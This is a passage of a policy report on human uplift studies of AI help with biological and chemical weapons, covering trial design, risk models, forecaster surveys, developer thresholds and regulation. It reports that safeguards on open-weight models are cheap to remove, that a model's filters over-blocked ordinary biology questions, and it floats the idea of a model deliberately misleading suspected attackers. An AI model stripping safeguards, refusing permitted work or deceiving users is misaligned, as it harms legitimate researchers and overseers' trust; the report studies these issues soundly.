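| The model also doubles the number of attempts | 20 | 6% | 5% | 17 years |
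| Everything else is 100 times harder | 10 | 6% | 0.05% | 3,300 years |

The trial measures only the change from 2% to 6%. If nothing else changes, the risk triples, but the trial can't show whether it triples from one attack in 100 years or from one in 10,000 years.

Even the tripling may be an overestimate. People who succeed in the laboratory only because of the model are probably less capable than those who would have succeeded without it, so they are more likely to fail later. If their chance of getting everything else right were 2% instead of 5%, the risk would rise by a factor of only 1.8.

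Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a fuller model of this kind for attacks by individuals and very small groups. He multiplied six factors:

- the number of people with the means to try
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles outside it
- the share who would make an attempt in a given year
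- the chance that a release would start an epidemic
- the number of deaths that would follow

In his main scenario, a trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make the virus from 1% to 11%, and AI also helps people plan the operation. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. But the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try.

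Much of the sevenfold rise comes from Righetti's judgement rather than the trial result. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes, his central estimates give an annual chance of about 0.5%, three times the starting level. The rest of the rise assumes that the same AI would double the success of people with PhDs, raise that of less educated people tenfold, and make everyone without a PhD twice as willing to try. These are reasonable guesses, but no uplift study has tested them.

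### Routes and obstacles outside the study

A trial usually tests only one of the many routes an attacker could take, so it understates the danger if the model helps more on a route that the researchers left out. Paskov and colleagues warn that policymakers may read a result for one route as if it applied to all of them. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most evaluations in biology test whether models can guide someone through making a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the outlet that researchers understand the operational side less well.

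A trial can also overstate the danger by testing a route that few people would take. Righetti expects many would-be attackers to give up on biology because conventional weapons are easier. Help with a project they would have abandoned anyway adds little risk.

A trial also overstates the danger if attackers could already do the task it tests. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo made a lethal chemical and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway. The attack could have killed hundreds, but David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the cult hadn't worked out how to release the chemical effectively. A trial of help with chemistry would not have tested release, the step that limited the harm.

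The experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single obstacle stops every attack. Many of them compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one slice adds some risk, and removing several can multiply it. In his model, if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to try rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A study of one step will therefore understate the danger of a model that helps with several.

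### Paid volunteers and determined attackers

The students and other volunteers who stand in for attackers differ from them in ways that bias the result in both directions. A volunteer who works fixed hours for a wage may give up on a problem that an obsessive person would solve, which makes the study understate the danger. But volunteers also work in a safe, equipped laboratory with no fear of arrest, which makes the study overstate it. Righetti cites research showing that many lone terrorists are incompetent and prone to operational mistakes, so good students may do better than they would.

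RAND's cyber trial suggested that a model may help mainly by keeping discouraged people going. If so, a study will also overstate how much the model helps fanatics, who are less likely to give up anyway.

Short trials don't measure what persistent people could achieve. Righetti estimates that of those who put in at least a month, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In a survey he used, the median forecast was that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. On these figures, about 85% of the successes would come from people who put in at least six months, much longer than an eight-week trial.

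A longer trial isn't necessarily better. Most people give up early, so a model would increase the number of capable attackers most by helping ordinary people succeed within three to six months. Righetti therefore defines his danger threshold using a three-month trial, which is feasible to run.

Differences in money can also bias a result in either direction. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory, whereas Righetti counts only people who could pay for their own equipment. Providing free equipment makes a study overstate what poor attackers could do. A study of lone volunteers understates what a rich group could do, because the group could hire skilled staff.

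### Safeguards off in the study and on in the product

A study run with a model's safeguards off overstates the danger from ordinary users of the public version, and the better the safeguards work, the more it overstates it. Anyone who can defeat the safeguards is more dangerous than a study run with them on would suggest.

A study with safeguards off is also informative about open-weight models. Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading closed models, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. A trial of an unrestricted closed model may therefore be a fair guide to what people can get from an open one, now or after a short delay. It may even understate the danger, because people can customise an open model for a particular purpose, which the trial participants could not do with the closed one.

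### Why results go out of date

Leading models now appear within weeks of one another, but a trial takes months to plan and run. By the time researchers publish, the result usually understates how much the latest models can help people.

Users also improve. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same people would perform differently if researchers repeated a study six months later, because they would be more familiar with chatbots. Another said that studies often fail to distinguish how well people do with a model now from how well they would do if it were released and they spent several years learning to use it. This practitioner considered the second question more important for safety.

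An ordinary trial measures only how much a model helps people now. To learn about later use, researchers could give some participants months of practice or recruit people who are already expert at using models. For tasks done on a computer, the model's score without a human user gives a rough idea of what people may soon achieve with it. None of these methods would reveal techniques that nobody has discovered yet.

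The question about later use is especially important for open-weight models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards as users become more skilled. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model, so before releasing the weights it has to account for how skilled users could become with years of practice.

Measured uplift can shrink when the control group's tools improve. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet and 20% with a model. A few years later, free AI tools have raised the first figure to 25%, and a new model has raised the second to 30%. The uplift has fallen from ten percentage points to five, although more people can do the task than before. The old study's results now overstate how much one company's model adds and understate how many people can do the task.

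### Should studies test complete beginners?

Some critics think studies should focus on people with some training. Complete beginners mostly fail whether or not they have a model, so a trial with beginners may find no effect until models are very capable. By then, models might have been giving dangerous help for years to people who lacked only one or two pieces of knowledge. Not all past attackers were beginners. Investigators attributed the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five people in the United States, to a government biodefence scientist.

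One argument for studying beginners is that there are so many of them. If willingness to commit mass murder were equally rare among experts and non-experts, nearly all the willing people would be non-experts. A model that gave even a small fraction of them the necessary skill could create more attackers than one that made every expert more skilled.

Righetti's estimates make it possible to compare the two arguments. The shares of risk in this table come from multiplying his central estimates for each group:

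| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus, at baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it, with the assumed AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, at baseline | 30 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Would try, with the assumed AI | 30 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million |
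| Share of the risk, at baseline | 74% | 19% | 6% |
| Share of the risk, with the assumed AI | 21% | 60% | 18% |

Under these assumptions, the critics are right about the starting point, where people with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk despite their small numbers. Once AI becomes good enough, science graduates account for most of it. The result depends heavily on the guess that a biologist with a PhD is ten times as likely to try as another science graduate, and there is little evidence for any such figure. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

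The claim that trained people benefit first is also uncertain. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's study of written plans, but novices gained more than technical participants in RAND's cyber trial. People with some relevant training still look like the best choice for the next laboratory trial, because there are many of them and their success rates are less likely to be close to zero, which makes a change easier to detect in a study of a given size. Adding a group of complete beginners would show whether the gain extends to them.

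### How forecasters turn a result into a probability

Since nobody can observe how often AI-assisted epidemics occur, some researchers ask forecasters to estimate the risk. The largest such exercise is a 2025 study, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarises in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain levels of capability by early 2026.

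| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger AI safeguards and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts expected risk to rise fivefold if AI matched the virologists, and thought that protections could remove most of the danger. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already had.

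Anyone told to assume that AI will beat top virologists by 2026 also learns that AI is advancing faster than expected, and may raise their risk estimate for that reason. The estimates therefore don't isolate the effect of the tested ability, and they don't show that the risk is now 1.5%. The median was also slightly higher for a good score on a written test than for half of all non-experts actually being able to make a virus, which is odd because the second is much closer to the feared outcome. The medians seem too rough to rank capabilities by danger.

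The institute later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the Active Site trial. By then o3 had passed the virology threshold, but the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters may not have known about o3's result, or may have thought it less important than the 2025 experts did.

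*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a second survey of 65 of the 77 forecasters, taken after they learned that models had not significantly helped novices. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given that the middle half of the original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. That range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group.

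The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. This fivefold uplift raised their median risk estimate to only 0.7%, slightly more than doubling it. A smaller rise in risk than in skill makes sense if other obstacles remain and most newly capable people would never attack anyone.

For an actual repeat of the study, forecasters predicted that 7% of people with access to models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the 2025 experts badly underestimated progress on the virology test, and Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

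Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his model. Their median estimates were similar to his, at 0.1% a year before the assumed advances in AI and 0.6% after them. The agreement is limited confirmation, because they had read his draft and reasoning first. The ranges are more informative than the medians. His 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% before the advances and from 0.15% to about 13% after them. Estimates this uncertain can help a developer see which assumptions matter, but a decision shouldn't depend on whether the central figure is 0.6% or 1%.

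### Predicting uplift from similar tasks

Another way to predict uplift on a dangerous task from uplift on a safe one is to measure how similar the tasks are. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task with 18 numbers, for features such as its complexity, the biology it requires and how easily others could detect it. A formula would use these numbers to score how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

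No one could rely on the proposal yet. In the paper's worked example, a harmless task and a dangerous one have a similarity of 0.78, from which the formula gives an 88% probability that the harmless task is a valid proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the formula's values for illustration. With the same values, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% probability of being valid proxies. The standard for a valid proxy is also low. It requires a correlation of 0.25, which means uplift on one task explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other.

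Real data could improve the formula and show, for instance, whether uplift on written questions predicts uplift in the lab. But researchers could ethically collect that data only from safe tasks. In the worked example, the safe and dangerous tasks differ most in how detectable and reversible their effects are, and in how far and how soon the harm could spread. Data from safe tasks would show little about the effect of those differences, so the formula would be least reliable for the most dangerous tasks.

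### When agents do most of the work

Uplift studies assume that a person does the task and a model helps, which is becoming less true. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Those tools are currently hard for outsiders to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in one tool's database and struggled to understand the results.

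Physical work may change in the same way. *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's survey of trends in AI and biology, finds that automated laboratories that people can use remotely are removing the need for years of hands-on training. It says AI may, within a decade, be able to run experiments with no human involvement.

Researchers can still calculate uplift by comparing what people achieve with and without an agent, but the figure will mostly reflect the agent's own ability. Suppose 5% of novices succeed alone, an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and novices with the agent succeed 58% of the time. The risk ratio is 11.6, even though the novices add nothing to what the agent can do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest also dividing the joint result by the better of the two results achieved separately. Here that gives 0.97, because novices with the agent do slightly worse than the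 agent alone. Once this ratio stays near or below 1 for a task, testing the agent alone is cheaper and almost as informative.

A human trial would still be useful for studying the parts of a task that the agent leaves to its user, such as describing the goal, noticing the agent's mistakes and dealing with refusals. Researchers could train a randomly chosen half of a group of novices, have all of them supervise an agent, and compare the results to measure how much the user's skill still matters.

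If it hardly matters, the estimate of risk will depend mainly on how many people want to cause harm and what stops them from using an agent to do it. Righetti rates the public evidence on the number of willing people as weak. Uplift studies can't improve that evidence, because the researchers give their volunteers the goal. These studies also can't measure the danger from an agent that causes harm nobody asked for, because there is no user whose performance they could compare.

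## How do developers and governments use uplift results?

Developers use uplift results mainly to decide how strong a new model's protections should be. Several leading companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will add protections. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, companies differ substantially in how they define these thresholds and test for them. The same trial result could therefore trigger new safeguards at one company but not at another.

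### Which attacker, how much help, and compared with what

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical training, and the higher one concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

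OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of levels, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind and Amazon also have thresholds for help with weapons. This table compares the lower thresholds, with the date of each version:

| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Not stated |
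| OpenAI (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | People with few resources | "Significantly" assists them, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Not using generative AI |
| Amazon (February 2025) | People who are not experts in the subject | Expert-level instruction and "material uplift" that let them reliably produce and use a weapon | Other public research and tools |

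Google DeepMind revised its threshold in September 2025 to include people with medium resources.

None of these thresholds includes a number, so researchers have to decide what "significant" or "material" means in a trial. Amazon's researchers chose a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, but another team could choose a fifth.

The comparison in the last column affects what the control group should have. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so a control group with today's internet, which is full of AI-written text, has more help than the baseline includes. Under Amazon's wording, if a rival's free chatbot counts as a public tool, each new chatbot makes the threshold harder to reach. Amazon's own study avoided this by giving the control group an ordinary search engine. The baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold is what the team could do with only the best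 AI models of 2023, so progress since then counts towards the threshold.

The thresholds also cover different weapons. These versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, so a gain in radiological planning like the one Amazon found would not count towards either. A trial may test only part of what a threshold covers. Active Site's laboratory tasks were relevant to creating a biological threat, as in OpenAI's threshold, but they didn't test whether anyone could use a weapon, which Anthropic's and Amazon's thresholds include.

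### Showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and ruling it out

Suppose a developer decides that tripling a novice's chance of success would be dangerous. A trial that finds a risk ratio with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 6 shows that the model has crossed this threshold, and an interval from 1.1 to 2.2 shows that it hasn't. Small trials often produce inconclusive intervals, such as 1.5 to 4. The developer then has to decide whether to treat the model as safe or as dangerous until there is better evidence.

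Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time, which AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises, set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Existing models needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that could give serious help with CBRN weapons needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It applied ASL-3 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had done so, although it had been able to for every earlier model.

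The plan-writing trial was one of several tests behind the decision. According to the system card for the Claude 4 models, the risk would be acceptable if people with the model scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the control group, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, but the trial was too small to show that the true ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70, under ASL-2.

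Anthropic's decision was reasonable given these figures. A company that required proof of danger before acting would have released Opus 4 with weaker protections, and it could have avoided finding proof by running small trials. Requiring the company to rule out the danger gives it a reason to pay for a larger study, because the wide intervals from a small trial lead to more protection.

OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and carry out tasks on its own. The company treated it as "High" for biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as precautionary.

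Precaution hinders some legitimate work. Hindustan Times reports that the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update in August 2026 cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%. A more precise estimate of uplift would help a developer judge how much inconvenience to researchers is justified.

Once a company has added protections as a precaution, another trial with novices has less influence on its decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A trial showing that novices gain a lot would only confirm what the company already assumes. Only a large study could show that they gain little, which could justify relaxing the safeguards. These companies more urgently need to know whether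 their models have reached the higher thresholds, which mostly concern trained people.

### What the 2026 system cards rely on

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's biology ratings relied on tests of the model alone. On 30 October the company released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use, and rated it "High". The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, all of them benchmarks.

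Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains how one of these benchmarks contributed to the rating. The model answered each question about biological risk 32 times, and OpenAI scored its most common answer. That answer was right 78.3% of the time, just below the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of "High" capability. The model refused 9.4% of the questions, though it may have known some of the answers. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the indicative thresholds on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the rating.

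GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, has the same weights as GPT-Rosalind-6, but it scored only 63.3% before the adjustment because it refused 29.2% of the questions. Comparing the two models' unadjusted scores would therefore wrongly suggest a large difference in knowledge. OpenAI also cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and are not a full assessment of whether the model could cause biological harm.

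In November, OpenAI rated its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for biology and chemistry, according to passages of the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one exploratory test quoted from the card, the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model has to invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI ran these tests without human users, and they are more relevant to expert research than to helping novices.

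Anthropic still includes people in some of its tests. For its November 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, participants worked with the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

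These are opinions, and METR's trial of software developers is a reason not to rely on them. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview earlier in the year had a control group, which makes it much stronger evidence of uplift.

No report from the Mythos 5.2 exercise scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold. thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it. Anthropic more or less concedes this in its policy, writing that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This flexibility lets the company respond to unexpected evidence, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company changed its criteria after seeing the results.

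This difficulty also arises with risks other than weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of changes to the policy that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Amazon's retest

Amazon went further than most developers by testing its model again after changing it. The first study, done before the model's wider release, found uplift in radiological planning. Amazon then trained the model on adversarial examples aimed at the kinds of help that had produced the uplift, and updated its separate content moderation system. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests within the same framework.

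This is a sensible way to use an uplift study, because the first round identified a specific weakness and the second tested the fix by the same standard. A developer that added safeguards without retesting would have had to assume that they reduced uplift.

The evidence for the mitigations is weak, though. The paper's main text covers the retest in one sentence, without the number of participants or their scores. Because Amazon's rule requires statistical significance, a smaller retest would be easier to pass even if the model had not changed. To show that the mitigations worked, Amazon would need to report the new difference between the groups with its confidence interval, and ideally test the old and new versions side by side.

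The retest also doesn't show how well the protected model's safeguards would hold up against someone determined to get around them, because volunteers who meet a refusal may go back to the search engine instead. Measuring that requires red teaming by people skilled at such attacks.

### Why trials arrive too late

Outside testers often have only a few weeks with a new model before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An eight-week laboratory trial that began on the day SecureBio got access would have ended on 21 December, more than a month after the release, and recruiting participants and analysing the results would have taken additional time. Active Site's results came out in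 February 2026, about six months after its participants finished.

A developer could wait for a trial to finish, but it risks losing its lead when rivals are close behind. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei called this a substantial delay because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. An eight-week trial would take two weeks longer than the minimum delay Anthropic announced.

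Developers therefore rely on methods that take hours or days, including benchmarks, red teaming and expert review of the model's answers. These methods can reveal problems early enough to fix them before release. For example, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with some safeguards turned off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A laboratory trial would have taken too long to lead to that correction before the release.

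Quick tests can also go wrong. Infobae reports that OpenAI had to correct one of SecureBio's scores for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model could search the web during the test and the comparison models could not. Tests before a release also give little information about later changes to safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless biology questions one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. That change helped legitimate users, but safeguards could also weaken after a release without anyone updating the system card.

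A late trial can still be useful if it shows that a model has crossed a threshold. If last year's model made novices much more successful, this year's more capable model probably would too. But a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold soon becomes outdated. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, so a developer can't use Active Site's result to rule out danger from a 2026 model.

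### Who gets to see the evidence

A developer that runs its own uplift study can choose the task, participants, graders and threshold, and decide how much to publish. It also makes money from releasing the model. This could bias the results, and outsiders have few ways to check whether it has.

Secrecy makes uplift results harder to check. Paskov and colleagues note that published studies often omit important methodological details for safety reasons, and cite Anthropic's as an example. They were able to interview only one person from industry, and they think this was because of limits on what company employees can disclose rather than a lack of interest in the method.

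McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Many of its questions about benchmarks apply equally well to a trial with people:

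- What result would show that the model has a worrying capability, and what result would rule it out?
- Which version of the model did the developer test, and with which safeguards?
- Who were the people in the comparison group, and how did the researchers get their best performance?
- How uncertain is the result, and how far did the graders agree?
- How long did the company have to interpret the results before the release, and did anyone disagree with its interpretation?

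McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's controlled trial for the Claude 4 models as a valuable test that is less useful if outsiders can't examine its method. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that no developer's model report met all of STREAM's criteria. STREAM rates only how well a developer describes a test, so a badly designed trial could score well if the description was complete.

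McCaslin and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer leaves them out of the public report but gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Readers then don't have to take the developer's word that the withheld details support its conclusion.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. The public version marks each redaction, and at least 200 employees can read the full text. External reviewers see nearly all of it, and neither they nor their organisations may have a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic must arrange an external review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Heavy redactions in the section on weapons do not by themselves require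 a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request one for any report.

Companies can also change their own thresholds and security standards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before applying ASL-3 to Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, according to its log of changes. It called this a minor revision. A year later it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons to match the threat more closely. Publishing these changes lets people criticise them, but companies still write the standards they have to meet.

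The largest change came in February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic turned some of its earlier promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic's response to an uplift result now depends partly on what its competitors do.

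### What laws and public bodies ask for

The main laws and official guidelines on advanced AI require or encourage evaluation in general, but none requires a human uplift study. They leave developers to choose the methods.

The European Union comes closest to requiring uplift studies. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. The code lists human uplift studies as one suitable method, alongside benchmarks, red teaming and simulations. Developers that sign the code send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. The office could therefore examine an uplift study that a company considers too sensitive to publish.

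The main technical guidance in the United States is NIST AI 800-1, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on managing the misuse of powerful models. Following it is voluntary. Amazon's researchers cite its advice that evaluations should resemble how people are likely to use a model, which favours studies with human participants over written tests.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new models. The law counts expert-level help with CBRN weapons as a catastrophic risk. Developers may withhold details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the nature of what they withhold and keep the full version for five years. An uplift trial would be good evidence for such an assessment, but the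 law doesn't require one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Paskov and colleagues describe both state laws as requiring public reporting of safety evaluations. Neither law requires a company to show that its evaluations could have detected a dangerous level of uplift.

Amodei has proposed much stronger rules. According to Mathur, he wants mandatory tests run by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and he wants regulators to be able to block a release. Regulators could then make any company wait for a trial to finish, which a company's voluntary framework cannot require of its competitors.

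The United Kingdom has no equivalent law but does more of the research itself. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute commissioned RAND's cyber trial and helped run the persuasion experiments with expert debaters, so it has produced some of the best evidence that doesn't come from a developer. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

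The country's new AI Biosecurity Lab may be less suited to running uplift trials than its budget suggests. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will begin by working on early detection of biological threats and on vaccines and treatments. The announcement doesn't mention uplift studies, though they would fit the lab's broader mission of understanding biological threats, including those that AI makes possible.

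Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' contribution of up to £200 million consists of credits and access to models, not cash. Credits would cover the chatbots in a trial, but the lab would have to pay for staff, participants and laboratory work from its £100 million of government funding or from donations. It would also depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to the models it was testing. Its findings would be more credible if the companies agreed not to withdraw access or delay publication because of an unwelcome result.

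## Do uplift studies uncover new risks and inform public debate?

A developer deciding how to protect a model mostly needs an uplift study to measure the size of the gain. Some researchers also value these studies because watching people use a model can reveal dangers nobody set out to measure, and because the results can make the risk clear to non-experts such as legislators, journalists and voters. A study could do either without the other. For example, its discoveries might be clear only to a virologist. It might also produce a memorable figure that misleads almost everyone who repeats it.

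### What observers see that a score leaves out

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue most directly that uplift studies uncover new risks. They would give observations as much weight as scores, partly because they learned more than they expected from watching volunteers in the laboratory at Los Alamos. They argue that a model's abilities are neutral until someone uses them for a purpose, so researchers have to watch people use the model to understand how it could contribute to harm.

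Chat logs record what people asked and what the model answered, so researchers can trace a failure to the question, the answer or what the person did next. Interviews and written notes can show why someone ignored good advice. Open-ended tasks, unlike multiple-choice tests, let people use the model in ways the researchers hadn't thought of.

In Active Site's trial, only a later comparison of transcripts with laboratory notebooks showed how often the models had given people wrong advice.

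Observers tend to notice what they expect, so Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend having several observers take notes independently. They also want observers to record what participants do with the model, not guess what participants are thinking or feeling.

Participants' own accounts of how AI helped them can also mislead researchers. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 kinds of behaviour in their novices' written responses, using language models that had no information about which responses came from the treatment group. When participants said what kind of help had been most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose spotting errors. But access to models added 37 percentage points to the estimated share of responses in which someone corrected a major error, and did not significantly change how often people explained or researched things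 independently.

If that pattern is real, models helped most in a way that few participants noticed. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 67 points, and it depends on how accurately a language model labelled the text.

### New dangers or new reasons for failure?

Most of the surprises so far concern why models help less than expected. In Active Site's trial, both groups preferred YouTube to any single model. At Los Alamos, some volunteers disliked the voice of an early version of the system or complained that it interrupted them with questions, and some struggled to point the camera at their work. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, although some had seen participants use it too much.

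These findings still matter for safety because the obstacles they identify could soon disappear. A better camera or a less irritating voice could make a model more useful to a novice even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

A few findings come closer to revealing a new danger. RAND's cyber trial suggested that AI may keep discouraged attackers from giving up. Amazon's researchers reported uplift in radiological planning but not in biology, which had received most of the attention. That result was unexpected, but the researchers had planned to measure radiological uplift, so it doesn't show that observing participants uncovers dangers nobody was looking for.

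Zhang and colleagues suggest that well-meaning people might use a model to attempt biological work beyond their training and cause harm through carelessness. Their study took place entirely on computers, so it couldn't test this. A laboratory trial could test it with little extra work by counting safety mistakes in both groups.

They also suggest that a refusal may protect less well than a plausible wrong answer, because a determined person who is refused can look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer may follow it with more confidence and fail. The study didn't randomly assign people to receive refusals or false answers, so this remains a hypothesis. Acting on it would also be risky, because a model that deliberately misled suspected bad actors would sometimes mislead honest scientists.

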